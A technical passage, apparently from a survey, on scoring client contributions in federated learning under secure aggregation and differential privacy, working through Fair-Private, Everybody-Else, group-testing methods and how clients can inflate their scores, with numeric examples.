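In the earlier example with 500, 300 and 200 records, the shared model's parameter rises by 0.19, and hospital C's weighted update is 0.2 × −0.2 = −0.04. C can test models in which the parameter changes by 0 (no clients), 0.19 (all three), −0.04 (C alone) or 0.23 (A and B). Song and colleagues' method would use −0.2 for C alone and 0.29 for A and B, because it recalculates the weights for each coalition. Without that recalculation, a client's "solo" model moves only part of the way towards the model the client trained, and with nine clients of equal size it moves one-ninth of the way.

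The clients still have to agree on a test set and run the tests themselves. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give every client a copy of the test set in their experiments, and suggest that clients could generate synthetic test records so that they don't have to share real ones.

### Fair-Private

The four models give two marginal contributions for each client. One is what the client adds when it joins first, and the other is what it adds when it joins last, which is its leave-one-out score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues average the two:

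αᵢ = ½ [v(M₀ + Uᵢ) − v(M₀)] + ½ [v(M) − v(M − Uᵢ)]

They then rescale these averages to add up to the utility of the full group, and call the result the Fair-Private score.

In the three-hospital game, A adds 40 points if it joins first and 26 if it joins last, so its average is 33. B's average is (30 + 16)/2 = 23, and C's is (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The averages add up to 64 and the full group reaches 66, so multiplying each by 66/64 gives scores of 34.0, 23.7 and 8.3. These are close to the Shapley values of 33.7, 23.7 and 8.7.

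They are close because a Shapley value is also an average over coalition sizes. A adds 40 points to the empty coalition, 35 on average to a single hospital and 26 to the other two together, which average 33.67. Fair-Private uses only the first and last of these. It works well if a client's contribution falls steadily as the coalition grows, but less well if the contribution drops suddenly.

The earlier rare-disease example has such a drop. Each of the four hospitals with common cases adds 50 points if it joins before the other three and nothing otherwise, while the fifth, which has the rare cases, always adds 50. The Shapley value gives the fifth hospital 50% of the credit, but Fair-Private gives it only 33%. If the rare disease made up 30% of the test set instead of half, the fifth hospital would still have the highest Shapley value, at 30 points compared with 17.5 for each of the others.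 Fair-Private would rank it last, because each of the others would average 35 points.

Fair-Private satisfies the efficiency, symmetry and null player axioms, but the rescaling breaks linearity. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this because a federation with a fixed budget needs scores that add up to a known total.

### Everybody-Else

Each client calculates its own Fair-Private score, so it could exaggerate it. In 2025, Pejó and Jaramillo Velez proposed that clients evaluate everyone except themselves. A client cannot separate the others' updates, but it can measure their combined performance. In this early version, each client tests the models on its own data, so the federation does not need a common test set. In a test with three clients and different amounts of noise in a breast cancer dataset, these scores were closer to the Shapley values than leave-one-out scores were.

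Jaramillo Velez and colleagues developed this into the Everybody-Else score, which uses a common test set and all four models. Client j measures how much the others add to its own update and how much they achieve without it, then averages the two:

eⱼ = ½ [v(M) − v(M₀ + Uⱼ)] + ½ [v(M − Uⱼ) − v(M₀)]

Client i's score is the sum of the other clients' evaluations divided by (N − 1)², where N is the number of clients. One factor of N − 1 averages over the evaluators, and the other divides each evaluation equally among the clients it covers. As before, the last step rescales the scores.

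Hospital B's evaluation of A and C is (36 + 50)/2 = 43, and C's evaluation of A and B is (56 + 60)/2 = 58. A's score before rescaling is therefore (43 + 58)/4 = 25.25. A's evaluation of B and C is 33, which gives B a score of 22.75 and C a score of 19. The table compares the final scores and the payments from a $10,000 budget.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 33.7 ($5,101) | 23.7 ($3,586) | 8.7 ($1,313) |
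| Fair-Private | 34.0 ($5,156) | 23.7 ($3,594) | 8.3 ($1,250) |
| Everybody-Else | 24.9 ($3,769) | 22.4 ($3,396) | 18.7 ($2,836) |

Everybody-Else keeps the ranking but more than doubles C's payment. This flattening follows from the formulas. If V is the total improvement, v(M) − v(M₀), then eⱼ = V − αⱼ. Summing over everyone except i gives

score before rescaling = constant + αᵢ/(N − 1)²,

where the constant is the same for all clients. As long as the totals used for rescaling are positive, Everybody-Else ranks clients exactly as Fair-Private does, but the differences between them shrink by a factor of (N − 1)². With three clients this factor is 4, and with nine it is 64. Suppose the averages αᵢ of nine clients add up to V. A client responsible for 30% of the total would receive $1,141 of the $10,000, and a client that adds nothing would receive $1,094.

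Everybody-Else therefore violates the null player axiom. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example where three clients always add 0, 1 and 2 points, and the first still scores 0.75. They consider this a small drawback for scores that clients cannot directly manipulate. In a larger federation, however, it is a serious drawback for payments, because they would be split almost equally.

### How well the two scores rank clients

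Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested both scores in the same nine-client experiments as leave-one-out, with data unevenly distributed among the clients. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores computed in the tenth round and multi-round Shapley values, which require each client's separate update.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
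| Brain-MRI (tumours) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| PatchCamelyon (tissue samples) | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two new scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with Shapley values from full retraining, while the multi-round values had correlations of 0.97 to nearly 1, so hiding the updates made the ranking somewhat less accurate. In larger federations, the new scores correlated much better with the multi-round values than leave-one-out did. With 15 clients, their correlations were between 0.84 and 0.87, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for leave-one-out.

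These scores also need little computation. Nine clients together have to test 20 different models, while testing every coalition would require 512. When Jaramillo Velez and colleagues gave some clients wrong labels and used the scores to weight the updates, the shared model was almost as good as with multi-round Shapley weights.

These results support the rankings more than the payments. Before comparing score sizes, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score from all of them and divide by the mean, which removes the flattening in Everybody-Else. According to the formulas, the two new scores should then be identical, but their published distances from the multi-round values differ considerably, for example 0.11 for Fair-Private and 0.34 for Everybody-Else on ISIC2019. The code or the rescaling may not match the published description exactly.

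### Ranking clients by the rounds they join

If only some clients take part in each round, the server can estimate the quality of their data without any extra tests by the clients. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* describes a method in which the server measures the shared model's accuracy after every round and records which clients took part. A client probably has good data if accuracy tends to improve in the rounds it joins.

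The server could try to solve equations for each client's quality, as it can for the updates themselves when it has sums for enough different groups. But improvements naturally shrink during training, so the same client appears to add more in round 2 than in round 50. The paper therefore uses three simple rules:

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its participants gain a point.
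- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, its participants lose a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, its participants lose a point.

Suppose clients A and B take part in the first round, and accuracy rises by 6 points. It rises by 2 in the second round, with C and D, and by 4 in the third, with A and E. In the fourth, with D and E, it falls by 1. The third round raised accuracy more than the second, so A and E each gain 1 in score, while C and D each lose 1. D and E each lose 1 because accuracy fell in the fourth round. The final scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and E, −1 for C and −2 for D.

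The experiments used two image datasets, two types of network, and 5, 25 or 100 clients, and ran for 100 rounds. The clients had different shares of random labels, so their true order by data quality was known. The inferred order was positively correlated with the true one in all 12 settings, but the correlation was weaker with more clients. Leave-one-out was more accurate, especially in large federations, but it uses individual clients' updates.

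The method also detected some clients that reversed their gradients. On average, such a client scored 23 to 27 points below the honest ones in federations of five clients, but only 1 to 5 points below them in federations of 100.

The paper describes this inference as "a bug, rather than a feature" of federated learning. A phone network might turn on secure aggregation partly to hide whose data is poor, but anyone with the participation list, the shared models and a test set could still estimate whose it is. The suggested defences include having every client take part in every round, hiding who took part, and adding noise. Each would also make the method harder or impossible to use for rewards, because the rewards depend on the same calculation that reveals data quality.

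### Testing overlapping groups

Quality Inference does not work in a typical cross-silo federation, because every client takes part in every round. The server can instead create similar differences by requesting sums for several groups in the same round. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses this to find malicious clients. Each client belongs to one or more groups, and the server uses a small dataset of its own to test each group's combined model. The members of a group whose model does well are probably honest, and a client is a suspect if all of its groups do badly.

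In the main FedGT experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. In one test on CIFAR-10, five clients labelled horses as deer. The shared model mistook 38% of horses for deer without a defence and 5% with the better of two FedGT variants. On ISIC2019, FedGT also excluded honest clients with unusual data, which would be a serious fault in a payment scheme.

The groups must overlap in a way that keeps the server from isolating one client's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues measure this protection by the smallest number of clients that appear in any combination of the group sums. For their 15 clients this number is four, so the protection equals that of secure aggregation among four clients. A large group offers much stronger protection, as Lam and colleagues' image experiments showed.

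This guarantee covers only the group sums. If the server excludes nobody, it also receives the sum for all clients, which can expose a single update, as in the earlier example with five clients. A federation would therefore have to include that sum when it checks its groups.

FedGT classifies clients as honest or malicious but does not score them. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi and colleagues combine FedGT's groups with the rules from Quality Inference. The server compares every group with the others in the same round and with the groups in neighbouring rounds, and adds or subtracts points accordingly. They tested this with 15 clients, whose share of wrong labels rose steadily from the first client to the last. The table shows how well each method recovered this order after 20 rounds.

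| Dataset | Quality Inference with groups | FedGT | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even data | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| ISIC2019 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

Leave-one-out was almost perfect with evenly distributed data, but the combined method did better with uneven data. However, the share of wrong labels is an incomplete measure of contribution when clients have different data. A hospital with some wrong labels may still contribute more than the others if it has the only cases of a disease, and a good score should then rank it above hospitals with fewer wrong labels.

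Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object that group methods leave each client fewer others to hide among. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else avoid this because the server sees only the sum over all clients.

### What remains exposed

Hiding the updates leaves other information in the open. The table shows what the party that computes the scores still receives.

| Scheme | What it sees of the updates | Which accuracies it learns |
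|---|---|---|
| HESV | Encrypted models | Every coalition, on each client's test set |
| SecSV | Encrypted models | Every coalition, on each test record |
| Blockchain groups | Average model of each group, visible to all clients | Every coalition of groups |
| Fair-Private and Everybody-Else | Sum over all clients | Each client alone, and all clients but one |
| Quality Inference | Sum over each round's participants | The shared model after each round |
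| FedGT and *Detect & Score* | Sums for overlapping groups | Each group |

HESV, SecSV, Fair-Private and Everybody-Else all reveal how well each client's own update performs. A bank may not want the server's operator to know that its fraud data is much weaker than its competitors'. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else reveal this performance because clients report their marginal differences separately. With three clients, these reports give the server the utilities of all eight coalitions, so it could calculate exact Shapley values and would not need either approximation.

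Clients could avoid much of this by sending only the average αᵢ, since both scores depend on nothing else about a client. In the three-hospital game, A would report 33 instead of 40 and 26, and the server could not tell how much of the 33 A achieved alone.

SecSV could probably reveal less too. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum, and servers can add secret shares without reconstructing the underlying numbers, so in principle the two servers could keep each coalition's number of correct predictions as shares and reveal only the final scores. But they could no longer skip test records in the same way, because skipping requires revealing to the main server which records each model classifies correctly. On the MNIST task, SecSV took almost four times as long without skipping.

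Even then, the scores would reveal something about the clients' data, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Encryption cannot prevent this, because a federation has to read the scores to pay its clients.

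## Adding noise to updates or scores

Random noise can limit what people infer from the scores themselves, which encryption cannot do. A client can add noise to its update before sending it, which protects its records from the server. The server can also add noise to the finished scores. This protects the other clients' data from whoever reads a score, but the server still sees everything it used to compute the scores.

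When noise makes updates differentially private, the guarantee also covers the shared model and any scores that the server computes from those updates, because no further calculation on a noised output can weaken it (the post-processing property). The guarantee does not cover test records that clients send separately.

### How much noise a guarantee needs

Most of the methods below use (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which relaxes the earlier definition by adding an allowance δ:

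Pr[F(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The allowance δ is usually tiny, such as 0.00001, and is roughly the probability that the ε guarantee fails.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change in the output that one record could cause in any possible dataset. To protect whole clients, Δ has to cover the largest change that one client could cause. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

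σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε up to 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.84 times the sensitivity.

Suppose the three hospitals want to hide whether a fourth has joined. In the earlier example, A's Shapley value fell from 33.67 to 18 when hospital D joined with a copy of A's data, so Δ is at least 15.67 points. The noise needs a standard deviation of at least 76 points, more than the 66 points the hospitals achieve together. A's true score is 10 points higher than B's, but with independent noise on both scores, B would score higher than A 46% of the time.

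Hiding a single record could take far less noise. If the server could prove that no record ever changes a score by more than 0.05 points, σ would be about 0.24 and A would practically always stay ahead of B. Δ covers the most influential record in any possible dataset, so observing that typical records have small effects is not enough.

### Nearest-neighbour scores

This worst case makes it hard to protect the nearest-neighbour Shapley values that Wang, Zhu and colleagues attacked. In a dataset of N records, most values for a single test record are around 1/N. But if there are two classes and the dataset contains only one record, which has the right label, that record's value is 0.5, the improvement over guessing. If the classifier uses only the nearest neighbour, adding a record with the same label that is closer to the test record reduces the first record's value to 0.25.

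The sensitivity is therefore at least 0.25, even if the real dataset has thousands of records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise would have a standard deviation of at least 1.1, while the typical value in a dataset of 1,000 records is around 0.001.

In the threshold variant of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, which uses every training record within a fixed distance of the test record, a record's Shapley value depends on only three counts of the other records:

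- how many there are
- how many are within the distance
- how many of those have the right label

The server adds noise to the three counts and puts the results into the formula for the Shapley value. One more record changes each count by at most 1, so the sensitivity of the three together is √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3. At the same settings, σ is about 7.5, which is an error of less than 1% if 1,000 records are within the distance.

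The published version of this calculation omits the 2 under the square root, which would make the noise about 30% too small. For full test sets, however, Wang, Zhu and colleagues calculated the privacy loss numerically, because each test record has its own noised counts and the losses accumulate.

They flipped the labels of 10% of the records and tested whether the noised scores could still identify those records. The table shows the AUROC at ε = 0.1 for three of their 13 datasets. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Subsampling means computing scores from random samples of 1% of the records, which strengthens privacy because each sample leaves out most records. The noised threshold scores also used subsampling.

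| Dataset | Threshold, no noise | Threshold, noise | Standard, noise | Standard, noise and subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Phoneme | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| CPU | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Weakening the guarantee to ε = 1 improved the threshold scores by at most 0.03. Subsampling made the standard scores useful again, but computing them then took about 30 times as long.

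Detecting wrong labels is easier than setting exact payments, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the noise would make payments unfair. Their method also needs a trusted server that holds all the records and does not protect the test set.

### Scores from retrained models

Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, add noise to the scores of models that the server has to retrain for each coalition. They assume that one more record changes the utility of a coalition of k records by at most c/k, for some constant c. Small coalitions then contain most of the information about a record's value. To keep the error below α with probability at least 1 − β, the server samples about

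mₖ = c² / (2α²k²) × ln(2n/β)

coalitions of size k from n records. It therefore samples a hundred times as many coalitions of one record as of ten. Finally, it adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a normal distribution. The error guarantee covers the sampling but not this added noise.

In experiments with logistic regression, 100 records and ε = 1, the rank correlation between scores with and without noise was 0.89 on a diabetes dataset and 0.61 on census data. With c = 1 and the error settings from the experiments, α = β = 0.05, the formula for how often a score uses a particular record only drops below 100% at about 29,000 records. Below that size, the formula doesn't support the claim that sampling reduces the noise needed because any particular record is rarely used.

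The noise calculation also assumes uniform stability, which means that removing one record changes the model's loss on any other record by no more than a known amount. The assumption holds for regularised logistic regression, but Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not extend to neural networks, which many federations train.

Their guarantee covers the release of one score. Each record influences the scores of the 99 others, so if the server publishes all of those scores at ε = 1 each, the privacy losses total 99 under the simplest accounting. In the threshold method, the server can compute everyone's score from the same noised counts, so participants who pool their scores learn no more about anyone else's record than they could from those counts. Fu and colleagues call such differences a recurring source of confusion, because papers on private data valuation often don't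 specify who will see which scores.

### Noise on updates

A client that does not trust the server can add noise itself. It first clips any gradient longer than a limit C down to that length. Replacing one of its nᵢ records then changes the average gradient by at most 2C/nᵢ, a bound called the sensitivity. With C = 20, the sensitivity is 0.08 for a client with 500 records and 0.008 for one with 5,000. The smaller client needs ten times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee, which lowers its score further.

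*Towards Explainable Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning via Shapley Value-Guided Noise Injection* (Li, Gui and Wu, 2025) shows how far added noise can lower accuracy. In a federation of 100 clients, a CIFAR-10 model reached 84.3% accuracy without noise. With an existing method that uses a fixed noise level, accuracy fell to 73.0% at ε = 0.5 and 48.7% at ε = 0.2.

Their own method uses Shapley values to set the amount of noise instead of the reward. Each client splits its data into private and non-private parts, estimates how much of the model's accuracy comes from the private part, and adds more noise if that share is larger. Accuracy was 82.1% at ε = 0.5 and 76.0% at ε = 0.2. However, in the published formula, moving the share from 0 to 1 changes the noise by at most about 10% for batches of ten or more records, so the share probably explains little of the improvement.

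These values of ε also apply to a single round. A client took part in about 40 of the 400 rounds, so an ε of 0.2 per round adds up to 8 by the simplest calculation. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, that total guarantees very little privacy.

### Noise that grows with the number of evaluations

Scoring can make this accumulation much worse. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Value Estimation on Private Gradients*, study a method in which participants update a model one after another, in many random joining orders. Each participant has to send a new gradient for every order. Normally, more orders give more accurate Shapley values. With noise, they can do the opposite:

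1. With k orders, each participant releases k gradients. To keep the same overall guarantee, each gradient needs noise with k times the variance.
2. The loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a large error in the parameters affects the loss roughly as its square. The variance of the measured utility therefore grows with k².
3. Averaging over k orders divides this variance by k, which leaves a variance that grows with k.

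Going from 50 orders to 200 would therefore roughly quadruple the variance of the scores. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance grows this way for linear and logistic regression and, under further assumptions, for neural networks.

One experiment measured how noise affects the detection of wrong labels in MNIST, using 1,000 joining orders and Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every coalition the same weight. The AUROC fell from 0.985 without noise to 0.532 with it.

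The proposed remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its noised gradients instead of only the latest one. Averaging gradients that are already noised is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and it cancels much of the noise. The server also discards the earliest evaluations, when the average still covers few gradients. This raised the AUROC to 0.827. In simulated federations of 50 clients with 32 images each, ordinary noise lowered the AUROC by 0.195 on MNIST and 0.167 on CIFAR-10, while the averaged gradients lowered it by 0.081 and 0.042.

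The averages are inexact because they mix gradients from different versions of the model. Zhou and colleagues note that reducing the variance helps preserve the ranking but does not necessarily recover the scores participants would have had without noise. If a federation pays in proportion to scores, errors in the scores can change the payments even when the ranking is correct.

Methods that rebuild coalition models from clients' updates need less noise than full retraining. Once ten clients have sent their noised updates for a round, the server can test all 1,024 coalitions without any further loss of privacy. With full retraining, each client would take part in 512 training runs, and the noise in each run would need a standard deviation about 23 times as large to give the same privacy.

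### What privacy costs a client

Noise makes a client's update less useful, so its measured contribution usually falls. Suppose hospital B adds enough noise to halve its marginal contribution to each coalition. The table shows the Shapley values and the payments from a $10,000 budget.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 33.67 ($5,101) | 23.67 ($3,586) | 8.67 ($1,313) |
| Noise from B | 36.83 ($6,351) | 11.83 ($2,040) | 9.33 ($1,609) |

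B loses $1,546 by protecting its privacy. That money goes to A and C, even though the shared model reaches 58 points instead of 66. The Shapley values of A and C rise because B's weaker update overlaps less with theirs.

*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately builds this trade-off into its scheme. Each party chooses its own ε and sends a mediator summary statistics with added noise instead of updates. In linear regression, for example, the statistics are sums of products of the features and outcomes, which are all the model needs from the data. Each party sends them once, so its privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of coalitions the mediator evaluates.

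The value of a coalition is how far its statistics shift the parties' initial assumptions about the model's parameters. The mediator knows how much noise each party added and accounts for it, so noisier statistics shift the assumptions less and are worth less on average. The rule with the exponent ρ described earlier then determines the quality of the model each party receives.

The experiments used synthetic data, California house prices and diabetes records, each divided among three parties. Two parties kept ε at 0.2 while the third varied it from 0.004 to 12.5. As the third party raised ε, weakening its privacy, its Shapley value rose and the others' fell. It went from the least valuable party to the most valuable, although one of the others always had more data.

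The result depended on the mediator allowing for the noise. On the housing and diabetes data, when the mediator treated the noised statistics as exact, the party's Shapley value fell as it gave up privacy. Suppose the parties expect a coefficient near 0, its true value is 1, and the noise makes it look like 9. A mediator that ignores the noise will reward the party for the 9 as if it were an important discovery. Sim and colleagues also found that more noise did not always make predictions worse on the diabetes data, as it usually does. A federation that scores clients by test accuracy therefore cannot be sure that more noise will lower a client's score.

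The scheme works only for models with suitable summary statistics, such as linear regression, logistic regression or the last layer of a neural network. It guarantees each party a model worth more than one trained on that party's own noised statistics, but a hospital that can train on its exact records might still do better alone.

### Is it fair to pay less for privacy?

Sim and colleagues argue that if adding noise did not reduce their reward, parties would choose more privacy than they need, out of caution or convenience, and everyone would get a worse model. In the example above, B's noise made the shared model 8 points worse. If B still received its full $3,586, A and C would have good reason to add noise too.

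The opposing argument is that privacy is worth more to some people than to others. Kang, Pedarsani and Ramchandran (2023), in *The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning*, extend the Shapley axioms to users who choose different privacy levels. Two users who contribute equally at their chosen levels receive the same payment, even if one of them could lose a job if their data were exposed. Kang and colleagues also point out that people with a disease may be more reluctant to share medical data, which would bias the model. Higher payments for their rare data might compensate for this, but only if the utility function assigns that data a high enough value.

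Dividing payments fairly among users doesn't guarantee them a fair choice about privacy either. Kang and colleagues required a platform to divide payments fairly but let it choose the incentives. If users minded sharing only a little, the platform set payments so that everyone chose the least private option. If they minded a great deal, it offered nothing. In between, some users chose more privacy than others.

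Watson and colleagues warn that paying for valuable data, which are often sensitive, can coerce people to contribute or penalize them for refusing. The problem is worse when the client is a hospital, because the hospital chooses ε and receives the reward while its patients bear the risk. Sim and colleagues suggest that the mediator could set a minimum level of privacy for everyone, which seems necessary for patient data. Above that minimum, paying more for less noise is easier to defend, especially if the federation corrects for the extra noise that small clients need.

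### Hiding a record or a whole client

Sim and colleagues protect single records, not a party's whole dataset. This suits patients, although someone with several records needs a guarantee that covers all of them. It does little to keep an organisation's trade secrets private. Suppose 400 of a bank's 10,000 loans defaulted, and the bank reports that count with Laplace noise for ε = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 loans, which helps hide whether any one customer defaulted, but a competitor still learns that the default rate is close to 4%.

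Protecting a whole client takes far more noise than protecting one record. Replacing all of a client's records can change its average clipped gradient by 2C, compared with 2C/nᵢ for a single record, so a client with 500 records needs 500 times as much noise. In the threshold method, a client with 10,000 records could change each count by 10,000, so σ would rise from 7.5 to about 75,000.

Such a guarantee also conflicts with the purpose of scoring. Suppose it covers a client's own score at ε = 1, and a client with excellent data receives a high score 90% of the time and a low score the other 10%. A client with worthless data can then receive a low score at most e × 10% ≈ 27% of the time, so it must receive a high score at least 73% of the time.

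The conflict is less direct if each client sees only its own score and the noise needs to hide only the other clients. C's score can then depend on C's data as much as necessary, but only slightly on whether D has joined. Even then, a client whose data overlap with nobody else's loses half its Shapley value when another client joins with identical data, however large the federation is. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, hiding that change requires noise with a standard deviation 2.4 times the client's original score.

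## False reports and inflated scores

Strong privacy protection can make harmful manipulation harder to detect, as Kim, Choi and colleagues point out in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025). The server can measure how much hospital C adds if it can read C's update, but when secure aggregation hides the update, the server has to rely on what C reports.

### Clients that report their own scores

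The server cannot check C's leave-one-out or Fair-Private score, because only C can build the models needed for it.

Suppose C reports hospital B's results as its own. It claims to reach 30 points alone instead of 10, and claims that A and B reach 50 without it instead of 60. Its Fair-Private average rises from 8 to 23, and its payment from a $10,000 budget rises from $1,250 to $2,911. The false numbers do not look suspicious because an honest hospital with data like B's would report the same ones.

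The server might detect a cruder lie by comparing reports. If A reports scoring 40 points alone and C claims that A and B together score nothing, either A or C is probably lying. But this check requires separate results from each client, so it fails if clients send only their averages to hide how well their own models perform.

### Does Everybody-Else resist manipulation?

To prevent this, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues designed the Everybody-Else score, in which clients evaluate each other. They call a score manipulation-resistant if no client can directly manipulate its own score. A client's reports count only towards the other clients' scores, so Everybody-Else meets this condition until the last step, which rescales all scores to a fixed total. A client can then raise its own score by lowering everyone else's.

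In the three-hospital game, the honest evaluations are 33 from A, 43 from B and 58 from C. Each hospital's raw score is the sum of the other two evaluations divided by 4. If C reports zero for both of the differences it supplies, its evaluation falls from 58 to 0, and the raw scores become:

- A: (43 + 0)/4 = 10.75, down from 25.25
- B: (33 + 0)/4 = 8.25, down from 22.75
- C: (33 + 43)/4 = 19, unchanged

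The raw scores now add up to 38 instead of 67. C has half of this total, so its score after rescaling to 66 points rises from 18.7 to 33. The table compares these payments with those after the smaller lie, in which C reports B's results.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Private, honest | $5,156 | $3,594 | $1,250 |
| Fair-Private, C reports B's results | $4,177 | $2,911 | $2,911 |
| Everybody-Else, honest | $3,769 | $3,396 | $2,836 |
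| Everybody-Else, C reports B's results | $3,613 | $3,193 | $3,193 |
| Everybody-Else, C reports zero | $2,829 | $2,171 | $5,000 |

Everybody-Else limits the damage from the smaller lie, which earns C $357 instead of $1,661. But the hospital that contributes least can take half of the budget by reporting zero.

The same calculation works for any number of clients N. If client i reports the evaluation eᵢ and the other clients' evaluations add up to T, its share of the budget is

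1/(N − 1) × T/(T + eᵢ).

Reporting zero raises this to 1/(N − 1), whatever the client contributed. The weakest clients gain most, because an honest evaluation is largest when a client contributes little itself. A client can exceed 1/(N − 1) by falsely reporting a negative evaluation, unless the server rejects negative evaluations. But negative evaluations can also be honest, since the other clients' updates sometimes make a model worse.

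The possible gain is smaller in a large federation, but it can still reverse the ranking. In the earlier example with nine clients, the client that adds nothing can raise its payment from $1,094 to $1,250 by reporting zero, while the most useful client's payment falls from $1,141 to $1,125.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower the others' scores. They measured this influence with six clients on the Brain-MRI dataset and found that each client supplied between 13% and 31% of another client's raw score. These figures imply that the most influential client could raise its share of the budget from about 15% to 20% by reporting zero.

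They suggest two remedies, replacing the sum of the evaluations with a median or using anomaly detection, but report no tests of either. The median would not help with three hospitals, because the median of two evaluations is their average. With nine clients, each score would be the median of eight of the same nine evaluations, so there could be at most three different scores. The scores would be harder to manipulate but would no longer rank the clients properly. Anomaly detection might catch an evaluation of zero, but probably not one that matches B's.

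A federation could also drop the rescaling and pay a fixed amount per raw point. C would then gain nothing by lying, although it could still reduce the payments to A and B. Total payments could also differ from the federation's budget.

### Using different data for scoring

Clients can also manipulate scores that the server calculates itself. When the server retrains the model with different coalitions of clients, it cannot check that a client uses the same records each time. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that exploit this after the main model has been trained.

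Some schemes divide each client's data into blocks, score each block and add up the results. A block appears more valuable if the model trained without it does badly. The client that owns the block may help train that model, and so has a reason to train it badly.

In the experiments, three clients held 11 or 12 blocks between them, and one randomly chosen client cheated in each of 90 runs. When the clients held different records with the same features, cheating raised the cheater's Shapley value by 139% on average. The published figures imply that its share of the total rose from a third to about 80%. The increase was 106% in vertical federated learning and 210% in a mixed setting. Leave-one-out scores rose more than 500-fold in the first setting, largely because the scores without cheating were close to zero.

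The proposed alternative, Truth-Shapley, first computes an ordinary Shapley value with whole clients as the players, then divides each client's value among its blocks. A client's total therefore never depends on a model trained with only part of its data. The total rises with the performance of every model trained by a coalition that includes the client, so the client does best by making each of those models as good as possible.

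When a federation scores only whole clients, Truth-Shapley is the same as the ordinary Shapley value used in the earlier examples, so the attack is mainly a reason not to build client scores from block scores.

Truth-Shapley did not change under attack in any of the experiments by Zheng, Cai and colleagues, but this follows from the experimental setup. Their proof assumes that each client believes its full dataset gives the best model it can produce, and the cheating clients in the experiments never used anything better than their full datasets. A client that added public or synthetic data only for the scoring runs would violate this assumption.

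Rebuilding coalition models from saved updates prevents clients from changing their data between coalitions, because the server uses the same update from each client in every coalition. However, this requires the server to see each client's update.

### Higher scores without lower accuracy

Seeing the clients' updates may not be enough to detect an inflated score. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a client could raise its federated Shapley value while training appeared normal. They used three image datasets, three types of network and ten clients with different mixes of classes. The client with the lowest score added a little synthetic data to its own, partly to cover classes it lacked.

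This moved the client from last place to between second and seventh in all nine combinations of dataset and network. In the most successful case, on CIFAR-10, it rose to second place and its share of the total score increased from 5.5% to 16.8%. The 5.5% is puzzling, because Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest score from all scores before calculating shares. A client in last place should therefore have a share of zero, as it did in the other eight cases, apart from rounding.

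The shared model's accuracy in that case rose from 76.75% to 77.59%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves accuracy, but accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, by up to 4.4 points, and rose in the others, by up to 7.1 points. The losses were still usually much smaller than those from deliberately wrong labels.

Gao and colleagues also tried a common defence that removes updates unlike the rest. Although the server had every update, the defence identified the cheating client in at most 2% of rounds. Picking one of the ten clients at random would succeed in 10%.

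Whether this client cheated is also debatable. Its synthetic data may have helped coalitions that lacked real examples of the same classes, and the Shapley value rewards such help. However, the full federation already had real examples from other clients, so it may have paid more for little or no improvement in the final model.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, raise the same question about an attack in which a client optimises its update for the server's test set. In a federation of five clients with similar census data, the attack raised the client's GTG-Shapley score by 236% on average. It often improved the shared model too, and Pejo and colleagues suggest that the client may deserve the higher score. But better results on a known test set may not carry over to new patients or customers.

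This attack requires both the test set and the other clients' updates. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else give every client the test set, but secure aggregation hides the updates. Secure aggregation therefore makes this attack harder, even though it makes false reports easier.

Pejo and colleagues also tested an attack that lowers a rival's score. The attacker's own score fell more than the rival's, and repeating the attack damaged the shared model so badly that the server could easily notice. A client that only wants more money would have little reason to try it.

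### Scores that depend on the aggregation rule

Scores can change even if every client is honest. Pejo and colleagues compared federated averaging with four other rules for combining updates on CIFAR-10. FedProx and FedNova are designed for clients with different data or computing power, and Krum and Zeno are designed to exclude harmful updates.

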